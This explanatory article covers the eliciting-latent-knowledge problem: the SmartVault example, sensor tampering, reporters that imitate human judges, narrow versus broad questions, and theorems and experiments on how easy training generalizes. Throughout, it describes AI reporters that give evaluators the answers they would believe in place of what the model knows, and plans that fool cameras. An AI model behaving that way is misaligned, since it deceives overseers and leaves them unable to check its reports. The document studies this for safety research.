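# Narrow and broad elicitation of knowledge from AI models for evaluating long-term questions

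## Asking a model what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world when the people asking cannot observe the facts themselves. A model that forecasts the effects of a plan may rely on information about those effects that never appears in its output. Elicitation means getting that information out by any method, such as training the model to report it, questioning the model, or reading its internal states. Whether knowledge is latent depends on who is asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to an operator who cannot interpret the laser data. The distance to an obstacle is latent for the operator, even though the drone's software estimates it well from the same data.

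Some questions people want to ask such a model have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a room, while others don't, such as whether the world a plan would produce in three hundred years is good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and considered only questions with clear answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, published the report in December 2021, and later work still uses its vocabulary and central story.

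### The SmartVault

In the story, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can stop even sophisticated robberies when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, and so leaves that to an AI system.

The system's central component is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera images so far and a candidate sequence of actions. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People mark which videos in a sample of these forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their marks. A search procedure then goes through many candidate sequences and picks the one whose forecast video that model scores highest.

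This method is appealing because nobody has to understand the actions for it to work. A person who could never follow the plan can still look at the predicted video and see a diamond on a pedestal. But the search selects for videos that look good, and a video can look good even when the diamond isn't safe. Some action sequences might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a robber has taken it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Such plans get the same score as plans that protect the diamond, so the search does not favor the ones that protect it.

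Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is a sensible remedy, but they will not rely on it. A capable enough system carrying out complicated plans might get around any set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the security system itself is in an unstable position. The owner could also do without such a system, but Christiano and colleagues worry that if searching for incomprehensible plans turns out to be very effective, somebody will have strong incentives to do it anyway.

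### Why there is something to elicit

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor about what its forecasts don't show, which assumes that the predictor has that information. Suppose a plan ends with a robber covering the camera lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after the diamond has gone. The forecast must have used information about the tampering, because a forecast based only on the theft would have shown an empty pedestal.

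To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor as a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, then computes the probabilities of all the others, including those for the second part of the video, which give its forecast. If the forecast shows a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to be somewhere among the inferred variables.

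"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives informal signs that a model knows a fact, rather than a precise definition. Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this tracking is part of why the model predicts well. The model can also predict how people talk about the fact, so misunderstanding the question can't explain a wrong answer. These conditions exclude a model that predicts a diamond only because the camera has shown one every day so far. It would be right about the image but have no information about the tampering, so no method of questioning could elicit that information.

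The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions. It is a second output, or "head", on the same model, and it shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. The owner asks the reporter whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer for some plan is no, the owner rejects the plan, however good the video looks. The owner doesn't need to know how the trick would have worked.

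### Two reporters with the same score

People can train a reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. The natural approach is therefore to let an AI run the vault that is so weak that human judges can see everything that happens, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. The judges answer questions about these scenes, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. People hope the reporter will then keep answering honestly about plans that no judge could follow.

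Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator answers from what the predictor represents as true. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and describes that location in the person's terms. The human simulator does not use those variables. It computes what a human judge would conclude from the forecast video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

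*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers. A robber steals the diamond behind a screen that plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. He makes a series of attempts, starting with one second to put the screen up and halving the time on each new attempt. In the first nine, the camera catches the screen on its way up, which a judge would notice. Both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answer stays the same because what happens in the room has hardly changed, but the human simulator's answer changes to "safe" because a judge who saw that video would believe the diamond was safe.

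The training data contain only scenes like the first nine, on which both reporters answer correctly, so they score the same. If the judges get even one training answer wrong, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it repeats their mistake. The owner gains nothing from the simulator, because it approves plans whose videos would already have fooled a human viewer.

### Builder and breaker

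Christiano and colleagues look for a solution on paper, through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker responds with a test case that describes how the predictor and the human judges might reason. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or implausible. The breaker needs a new scenario if that objection succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

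Training on easy scenes was an opening move of this kind, and the breaker beat it with the human simulator. Another round comes from a contest that the Center ran in early 2022. Some entrants noticed that when two worlds produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, the simulator gives the same answer for both while the translator gives different answers. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a judge would find believable given the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but carry no information about where the diamond is.

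One possible failure is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely that failure is. A strategy that fails when the model is a tidy Bayes net is not yet a solution, even though nobody expects real models to be like that. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defends this strict standard on the ground that methods which depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after the systems pass human level, with little warning and little time to invent replacements. A researcher can also reject many strategies on paper in the time that one experiment takes. The drawback is that the game doesn't measure how often a method would fail on actual models. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the contest, grants that the counterexamples may never come up in practice, so a reader who expects honest reporting to come easily in real systems can accept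 all of them and stay optimistic.

The game also explains the preference for plain questions. Both players must accept the outcome of a round, so the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. One such case is a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original. If someone instead replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, the players could argue indefinitely about whether the original diamond was still in the room, without learning anything about the training strategy.

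No strategy has yet won the game to general satisfaction. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible at all, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Prizes went to entries that survived the counterexamples known until then, but the organisers had a further counterexample for each of the main prize-winning ideas they described. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from 2024, lists most of the approaches in the 2021 report as ones ARC no longer pursued. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. Christiano, who returned as its executive director in August 2026, puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10% in *Returning to ARC*.

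The problem statement has lasted better than the proposed solutions. On its website, the Alignment Research Center still refers readers to the 2021 report for its wider agenda, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains the problem by contrasting the direct translator with the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues have since formalised the problem and proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model.

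### The narrow problem and the broad one

The narrow problem is to get honest answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The broad problem, which Christiano and colleagues call more ambitious, is to get good answers to questions that are ambiguous, require concepts people lack, or ask how good an outcome is. It includes the natural question to ask a system that chooses between plans: "How good are the consequences of this plan?"

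Whether researchers have to solve narrow or broad elicitation depends on how people will use the answers. Guarding a diamond overnight requires only narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues also imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania that is so complicated that no human can tell whether its products are tiny drones designed to kill everyone. That question is also narrow, despite the stakes, and a model that answered it honestly would remove the danger of approving the factory by mistake.

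People usually choose large plans, though, for their results over decades or longer, which are the results they are worst placed to judge. An inspector could in principle walk into the vault and look, but nobody can inspect the society that the factory's products will have helped to create a century later. Even a complete and truthful list of plain facts about that society might not let a reader decide whether it was better than the alternatives. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* accepts that judging very distant futures would take facts that narrow elicitation cannot even explain to people, along with ideas that nobody has yet. Its example is an alien form of life, whose moral importance people may not yet have the concepts to assess.

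If choosing good plans requires that kind of judgement from the model, then a perfect solution to the 2021 problem would still leave the search without a score to maximise. It would rule out plans that lead to stolen diamonds or factories that kill people, but it could not identify which of the remaining plans had the best long-run results. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that the problem is easier than this, because people could use narrow answers to stay safe while they grow wiser, and leave the hard evaluations to their future selves. If they are right, it would be a mistake to reject a method for being useless on moral questions, because it may still be all that safety requires. They would begin with the narrow problem in either case, because researchers can at least agree on what counts as a failure there.

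## Which questions are narrow and which are broad

Christiano and colleagues call a question narrow if people already find it meaningful and its right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. A question that fails either condition is broad.

### What the definition requires

People need to understand the question, but not the events that determine its answer. An attack on the SmartVault might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no physicist has discovered. The owner couldn't understand that attack even if she read the full plan, but she still knows what it means for the diamond to be gone.

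The person "who understood what was happening" is imaginary, so a question can be narrow even if nobody alive could answer it. Whether a question is narrow depends on the situation as well as the wording. "Is the diamond still in the room?" stops being narrow if somebody has replaced the stone atom by atom over many years. A designer can't rely on a list of narrow questions written in advance, because a strange enough plan could make any of them ambiguous.

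Important things may also happen that people have no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation will miss these. It gets honest answers to the questions people ask, but not a full account of what they would want to know, which someone choosing between plans for the next three centuries would probably want.

### When the model knew better

A reporter can give a wrong answer because the predictor is mistaken, and no method of questioning could prevent that. The reporter is only required never to give an answer when the model unambiguously knows that a different one is better. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of "knows" until somebody has solved the problem, but they give seven informal signs of knowledge. An example that clearly showed all seven would be strong evidence that the model knew.

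Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy at midnight, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. The question is about something definite in the world, the diamond's location, and it had the same plain meaning in all the relevant training examples. The reporter's answer is far from the right one. (For a question about a quantity, such as the diamond's weight, the gap would have to be large compared with the uncertainty about the weight and any vagueness in how people define it.) The diamond's location also has effects that people can observe and roughly understand. For example, stealing the diamond leaves its pedestal empty unless someone puts something in its place.

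The other four conditions concern the model. First, it must model how people talk about diamonds and rooms well enough to predict what they would say about imaginary thefts, and it must answer correctly about thefts that people can see, at least where training rewards correct answers. Second, which forecasts score well must depend on where the diamond is. Third, some feature of the model's computation must track the diamond, and this tracking must help the model score well. Fourth, the same feature must be helping on this particular night. Glass throws weaker flashes of colour than diamond, so a forecast of slightly duller footage after midnight scores better than it would have if the real diamond had stayed. The model has then used the swap to improve its forecast, even though a human viewer might never notice the difference.

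A perfect copy is harder to judge. If the footage would be identical with or without the theft, the forecast scores equally well in both cases, so the last condition seems to fail. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat a convincing fake as a clear case of knowledge. If the vault's own machinery will put the fake there, a model that predicts a diamond on camera for that reason very likely understands that the real one is gone. This doesn't contradict their conditions, because they don't claim that every case of knowledge meets all seven. People could still dispute whether a model really knew in some cases, but they see little need to settle those disputes while every existing method fails in cases that nobody would dispute.

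The conditions are also much easier to apply to a robbery than to a distant future. A model may forecast tomorrow's footage equally well whatever happens to the city in a century. Its scores would then not be evidence that it contains knowledge of the city's fate, however clear the question is.

### Asking why things look normal

A forecast video might show people who are going about their lives and seem content. A viewer will assume that the AI met these people's needs and kept them safe, so they carried on as usual, and that working sensors recorded them. Other explanations would fit the same video. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a film. The figures on screen could be automata, or actors trained to look happy. They could even be the original people, with tiny computers now controlling some of their neurons.

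In each of these cases, things look normal only because someone made them look that way. A screen in front of the camera could show anything, and it shows a family at breakfast because someone chose that picture. Machines that control a person's neurons could also produce a much wider range of behaviour than she would on her own, so if she seems her usual self, whoever operates them must be imitating her.

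Christiano and colleagues base their test for narrow elicitation on this. The reporter must let people distinguish the ordinary causal history they have in mind when they see the video from any other history that would look the same. Suppose a kidnapper has replaced a woman with a double. If people ask why the woman on camera looks like the one who was there yesterday, the reporter must not answer that she is the same woman and that people don't change much in a day.

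The AI doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, though, which may have involved technology that nobody has words for. It can answer that something happened that the questioner wouldn't understand, or even that the resemblance is due to chance, if "chance" covers everything that people treat as noise instead of modelling. Either answer is enough for someone deciding whether to approve a plan, but wouldn't help a detective. People do not normally stay recognisable from one day to the next by chance, so a viewer who hears that this woman did has good reason to reject the plan.

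The test also limits what counts as a failure of a training method. To defeat a method, a breaker must show that the model hid something that matters, and under this test a detail matters only if it changes the ordinary story.

### Border cases

Christiano and colleagues think research on elicitation should mostly ignore border cases, because a method with no unambiguous failures may already be good enough to use safely. They still work through several to make the definition clearer.

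In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between one and ten, and Bob answers "seven" because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field around a neuron. If someone asks the reporter why Bob said seven, "randomness" is an acceptable answer. People have no further explanation for such a choice, and they know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as they do about the machines.

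Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob answers "Paris". This time people can explain the answer by saying that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. They don't know how a brain recalls a fact, but their explanation refers to something that happens in Bob's head. If somebody had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

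Both scenes have machines in Bob's brain, but only in the second have they taken over something that the ordinary explanation attributes to Bob. Even a very rough explanation can therefore give the reporter something to be honest about. Where people have no explanation at all, narrow questions won't reveal interference. This is a serious gap, because much of what people do from day to day looks random to an observer, and someone could influence them through that behavior.

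In the chair case, a model describes the world as constantly changing physical fields instead of using people's categories. A person asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the model should answer yes. The model may represent no lasting object there, but the person uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05, and that explanation is correct.

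Suppose someone took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. The model must not answer that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it, since the two look alike only because someone picked a good match. The model also must not give this answer if someone swaps the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. It is plainly false that the chair has just been standing there, even if philosophers could argue about whether the result is the same chair, as they have about the ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replaces every plank. People can often deal with an ambiguous question like this by asking why the thing looks the same instead of whether it is the same.

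That works less well when people's own theory is wrong. Suppose people blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and the model's predictions depend on viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would want the answer to be yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people call miasma. If a bioterrorist had used the guest list to poison all ten, they would want the answer to be no, because the poisoning matches that pattern only by coincidence. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method for failing here. They think the concept of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and that how to use it correctly is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

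The honest answer to the party question isn't very helpful, either. People who hear "yes, miasma" may air out the room when they should be keeping the sick away from everyone else. Learning about viruses would help them more, but explaining a new concept is a task for broad elicitation, so a reporter can pass every narrow test and still leave people with a false theory of what is harming them.

In the last case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so narrow elicitation doesn't have to settle whether the result is one. People can ask where it came from instead. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody doubts that this early plant was a strawberry plant. The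 new object has no such history, and the best explanation the model can offer in people's own terms may be that the object's atoms came together by chance.

Someone who wants a strawberry with an ordinary history can therefore get one without defining "strawberry". The method is cautious, since it would also reject an artificial strawberry that was just as good to eat. It also depends on a chain of familiar steps leading back to a familiar past, and the distant future may contain few such chains. If unfamiliar processes produce most of what exists in three hundred years, the reporter could truthfully answer "something beyond your ken" to nearly every question about where things came from, and that answer would no longer distinguish good futures from bad ones.

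### Ontology identification and the pointers problem

The difficulty with the chair is that the model divides up the world differently from its users. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, had studied this problem before the SmartVault example, under the name ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to represent the world. Identifying the AI's ontology means matching it to the human one, so that the AI can use goals that people state in their own terms.

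John Wentworth's pointers problem is nearly the same. The task is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model of the world, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model. For the SmartVault, this means finding the calculation on the predictor's variables that gives the value of "the diamond is in the room".

Christiano and colleagues considered calling their 2021 report "narrow ontology identification". It aims for good answers only in cases as straightforward as sensor tampering. In earlier discussions, researchers often focused on edge cases and hoped for a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. The report leaves aside how people's goals should carry over to an unfamiliar world, which other researchers study as "model splintering". It also assumes less about the predictor, which need not contain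 anything that people would recognise as a model of the world.

A question can be narrow even if the AI's ontology doesn't match ours. Christiano and colleagues describe one such mismatch, in which an AI makes long-range predictions from principles of sociology so foreign that they don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. Whether the mayor still believes in God would be a narrow question even for this AI, because people already know what they are asking. Translating the AI's variables into an answer might still be extremely hard.

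They have no general account of what makes a translation correct. Their intuition is that both the predictor and the person make good predictions because parts of their models correspond to parts of reality, so a correct translation goes from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the person's. This gives a further reason to treat "Is the diamond in the room?" differently from "Is this a good future?" Both models can have parts that correspond to a diamond. It is less clear what the person's variable for miasma corresponds to, and people disagree about whether goodness corresponds to anything in reality.

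Some researchers doubt that anyone can solve the narrow part of the problem without the broad part. They argue that people's values influence how they revise their concepts in sufficiently novel situations. A data set of plain factual questions leaves those values out by design, so a reporter trained on it would learn how people use "alive" today, but not how they would extend the word to a case that nobody had imagined. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an online post, asks where the information about values would have come from if the task requires an understanding of human values and a narrow data set still turned out to be enough. One commenter's first reaction was that it came from assuming a true boundary between right and wrong answers.

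This argument is strong against the hope that training on narrow questions will also produce broad elicitation. It is weaker against narrow elicitation itself, because a question stops being narrow once people would have to revise their concepts to answer it. Narrow elicitation still faces some difficulty, because the model will not flag that it has gone beyond ordinary concepts unless it can identify where their range ends, and people may disagree about that, too.

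### Clear meaning and checkable answers

A question can have a clear meaning even when nobody can check the answer. An answer is human-checkable if people can establish, alone or with help, whether it is correct. Clear meaning and checkability are easy to confuse because the question of whether the diamond is on its pedestal usually has both. Christiano and colleagues don't classify questions by both properties, but separating them makes it easier to see what narrow elicitation would have to achieve.

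| Question | Is the right answer unambiguous to an informed person? | Can people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal after a clumsy robbery in full view? | Yes | Yes, from the video |
| Is the diamond in the room after a plan that nobody can follow? | Yes, unless the plan creates a border case | Not from the video; perhaps by entering the vault afterwards |
| Will any humans be alive in a century if we carry out this plan? | Yes, in most futures | Not for a century |
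| Is this the ship that left port, now that the crew has replaced every plank? | No | They can check each plank, but this doesn't settle the answer |
| Was miasma present at the party? | Partly | They can check who fell ill, but not whether the theory fits |
| How good will this plan's consequences be over three hundred years? | No | No, and waiting may not be enough |

People have reliable answers to train on only for the first question. They could answer that question themselves, so they need narrow elicitation for the second and third.

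The question about human survival is narrow, though it may look speculative, because the difficulty is in the forecasting. A person who knew what would happen could answer it without any new moral ideas. If a model has correctly predicted the outcome but gives a false answer, narrow elicitation has failed. If the predictor never made a forecast, elicitation hasn't failed, because even a perfectly honest reporter would have no forecast to pass on.

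In the case of the ship, by contrast, inspectors could record the age and origin of every plank and still disagree about whether this is the ship that left port. If the port authority adopted a rule that a ship keeps its identity as long as it keeps its name, everyone would give the same answer. But they would be answering a new question, about what the rule implies, so their agreement would not be evidence that the original question had a right answer.

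Over a hundred years, even "alive" and "human" may become less clear. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the world is going well, nobody will have to consult the model about borderline cases of being alive, healthy or happy, so something has already gone wrong by the time such a question becomes ambiguous. This argument is convincing for questions about tomorrow but less so over a century, because people might freely choose changes to their bodies or minds that make it unclear whether "human" still applies to them. A test that treated every such ambiguity as a disaster would reject some futures that the people living in them had good reasons to want.

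The question about three hundred years of consequences has neither property. The facts would become known over time, but people who knew all of them could still disagree about how good the result was.

### Whether there is a single informed answer

All of this relies on an imaginary person who knows what is going on. In the online discussion of the 2021 report, one reader objected that there is no such state as knowing all the facts. Someone can be told the facts in many ways, and even in mildly interesting cases these can lead her to different judgements. On this view, appealing to her fully informed judgement is like asking a logician to use "the true model" of a set of axioms that many different models satisfy.

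An obvious fix is to inform people in many different ways and average their judgements. The reader accepted that this may work where people tend to converge on a few sensible answers. But people sometimes have views about how they should receive certain information, and would call a plain average biased. In other cases they don't converge at all, and the AI should then notice that they are judging badly and give their opinion little weight.

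Christiano replied that the AI only has to avoid answers that are unambiguously bad. If any way of revealing the facts would lead a person to defensibly agree with the AI, then the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad and the AI may give it. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently but it would be catastrophic for the AI to miss the "correct" judgement. He also pointed out that the project never tries to answer questions of the form "How good is this outcome?", but he granted that his position was still open to reasonable objections.

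The reader answered that people do sometimes make catastrophic judgements. Coming across such a case by accident might not be fatal to the approach, but an AI that searches for plans people will approve may be pushed towards the cases where human judgement is at its limits. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that the order in which people learn things does affect what they believe, but that elicitation also fails in cases where the order hardly matters, and researchers can work on those first.

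Christiano's reply is largely sufficient for narrow questions. The diamond's location doesn't depend on whether its owner first hears about the screen or about the robber. Path-dependence could even help to distinguish narrow questions from broad ones. A question would be narrow if every reasonable way of informing people led them to the same answer, and at least partly broad if their answer depended on how they were informed.

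But Christiano's standard is looser, since it permits an answer if even one way of revealing the facts, rather than every way, would win defensible agreement. On a large group of questions, different ways of revealing the facts would win defensible agreement for different answers, so the AI may give either one. This does little harm if the AI is reporting on a single plan that somebody else has proposed. If it is searching through millions of plans for one that people will accept, it can look for plans that depend on those questions and always give the more favourable permitted answer. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much the word "defensibly" rules out. Christiano's reply leaves this to human judgement, which the reader expects such a search to strain.

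## Training on answers that humans can check

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer and hope that it also answers other questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to infer what is happening to forecast the video. Translating that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer questions.

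In the SmartVault example, however, the same training could also produce a human simulator, even though every question was narrow. For long-term questions, the reporter's honesty also has to extend from answers people can check, such as what a plan has done by Friday, to answers they can't yet check, such as what the plan will have done in a century.

### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues stated the problem mathematically in June 2026. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from cause to effect. It resembles the SmartVault's Bayes net, but has extra nodes for the agent's decisions and the score the agent receives in training. Every variable has its own name. A question refers to one variable by name, and an answer gives a value for it.

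One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about weather reports, which list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can read the reports too, so they can reward a correct answer about the temperature. No instrument measures the sunshine. The AI may still be able to infer it, because sunshine affects the temperature, but the developers can't make the reward depend on something they don't know.

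An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the agent's own best guess. In symbols, suppose the agent has observed o. Its answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities. If the weather AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, then its honest answer is sunshine, even on a day that was in fact foggy.

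People can honestly report what they believe and still be wrong, either because they lack information or because they misunderstand the information they have. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally repeat a wrong offside call, because he has no way of knowing better. Another referee might overrule perfectly accurate linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent makes neither kind of error if it observes enough to settle the question and is capable enough to use what it observes, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

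Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the model's best guess because language models mostly make plain assertions instead of stating probabilities. They accept that other readings of a question would need other definitions. Their definition suits a question about a diamond better than one about the next hundred years. Under it, a model that gives humanity a 51% chance of surviving a plan and a model that gives it 99% would both honestly answer "yes", but anyone choosing between plans for the next century would want to know the probability as well.

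### Two impossibility results

Rewarding an agent whenever its answer was true would encourage honesty during training, because the agent's best policy would be to say what it believed, even if it was sometimes mistaken. But in practice an evaluator assigns the rewards and can only compare each answer with its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts this guess an evaluation simulator, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

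Suppose an engineer labels 100 pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, and an honest reporter can recognise every fault. If all her labels are right, the honest reporter and the simulator both score 100. If she missed two bugs because she always trusts one library function, the simulator can learn this habit and reproduce both errors, so it still scores 100. The honest reporter scores 98 because it correctly reports the two bugs she missed. If she had instead hit the wrong key twice, the simulator couldn't predict the errors from the code, and both would probably score about 98.

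| Labels on 100 pieces of code | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 100 |
| Two errors that follow a pattern | 98 | 100 |
| Two random slips | 98 | 98 |

Theorem 5.1 is about evaluator errors that follow a pattern. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. They call an agent robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected score in every situation that training covers. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. An answer scores when it matches the evaluator's, so such an agent must give the evaluator's most likely answer even when it believes something else.

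The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best policy must change when the probabilities in the environment change, and the agent's answers must not influence anything else that affects its score. An exam fits the second condition better than an adviser whose answers decide which plan people carry out. The proof also covers only the situations in training. A reporter that had learned to excuse one library function but was honest about everything else would count as dishonest, though a programmer who knew about the exception could still find the reporter very useful.

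Theorem 5.2 covers the case of the hundred correct labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, the algorithm could return any of them. Then the strategy may produce the simulator. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. An agent with either goal gets full marks in training, because the two answers differ only in later situations where the evaluator is wrong.

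Theorem 5.2 shows that perfect labels cannot rule out the simulator, but it doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. The simulator could still be rare, so a developer who expects networks to learn honest reporting by default can accept the theorem without changing her mind.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 does not apply to a strategy that favours an honest reporter over an equally capable simulator. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions first, so training might produce the honest reporter if translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than modelling a human judge. Developers would need reason to believe this is true of their own model. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of pushing training towards the honest reporter, and argued that none was sufficient in the worst case. Requiring a higher score doesn't help, because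 the simulator already gets the maximum score.

Other strategies use the agent's internal states, sometimes to search for its beliefs without human labels. Developers can also try to improve the evaluator, since the theorem applies only if the evaluator would be wrong somewhere.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about one of those variables. This excludes the chair that the model represents as changing physical fields, and most of broad elicitation, where people may have no agreed variable to point to. Friedl and colleagues wonder what an honest answer would be if the question's variable corresponded to nothing in the agent's model. Their questions also concern the values of variables, not the causal structure connecting them, whereas the 2021 test for narrow elicitation depends on asking why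 a scene looks normal.

The negative result holds without these assumptions, because a method that guaranteed honesty in general would also guarantee it in the simple case, where the theorem rules out such a guarantee for indifferent strategies. The encouraging result, that capable, well-informed agents are truthful whenever they are honest, is harder to extend. It assumes that the question has a true answer that both sides can refer to, and "Is this a good future?" may not have one.

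### How far training on easy questions carries

Experiments can show which answers real training tends to produce. The best-known ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models now several generations old.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weaker model takes the place of human judges. It labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the stronger model avoided some but not all of the weaker model's errors. It did better if it was first given some extra training on unlabelled material related to the task. This supports the idea that a model can correct a bad label more easily when it already has a clear representation of the concept.

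The same work tested training on correct labels for only easy cases. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate players. Models trained on puzzles rated 1200 or below did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports more encouraging results. The experiments compared the scores on hard questions of an unsupervised model, a model trained on easy questions, and a model trained on hard ones. Training on easy questions closed 70% to 100% of the gap between the unsupervised model and the model trained on hard questions. If those two models got 50% and 80% of the hard questions right, the model trained on easy questions would get 71% to 80% right. The benefit may begin to shrink once the test questions are much harder than the training questions. Developers can't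 easily tell how large that difference in hardness is, because several reasonable measures ranked different questions as hardest.

A third approach uses easy questions to train a model that judges answers rather than one that produces them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. It trained a verifier to assess solutions at levels 1 to 3, then used the verifier's assessments to train another model on harder problems. This could outperform standard training on all five levels, even though human supervision covered only the easiest three. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, and people may be able to use the same advantage.

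All these experiments need an answer key to score the models on hard questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges that its tests therefore cover only questions that people have already labelled reliably, and that the models may have memorised some of the answers. "Hard" in these studies means hard for a model or a student, rather than impossible for anyone to check.

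Good scores on such tests also can't distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator, because a model that perfectly imitated a competent mathematics teacher would get the level 5 problems right too. The weak-to-strong experiments come closer to addressing this concern, since the teacher is wrong on some questions, and the student did copy some of those errors. A more capable student might correct more of its teacher's mistakes, but it might also get better at predicting them, which is the case Theorem 5.1 describes.

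### Telling the model how good its judge is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, addresses errors that follow a pattern. Its method adds a description of the evaluator and their weaknesses to each training example. When people later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator and hope the model answers as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, the model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. It also saw a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility, s. When the user was wrong, the model received a basic reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing. Training used values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, so the model sometimes received a higher reward for agreeing with a mistake than for pointing it out.

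The reward gives a model little incentive to be honest if it cannot see s. If the values of s are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong sum earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. Agreeing with a right sum earns at least 1, and rejecting it earns nothing. A model that always agrees therefore does as well as one that checks the arithmetic. A model that can see s can learn to agree with mistakes only when the evaluator rewards doing so.

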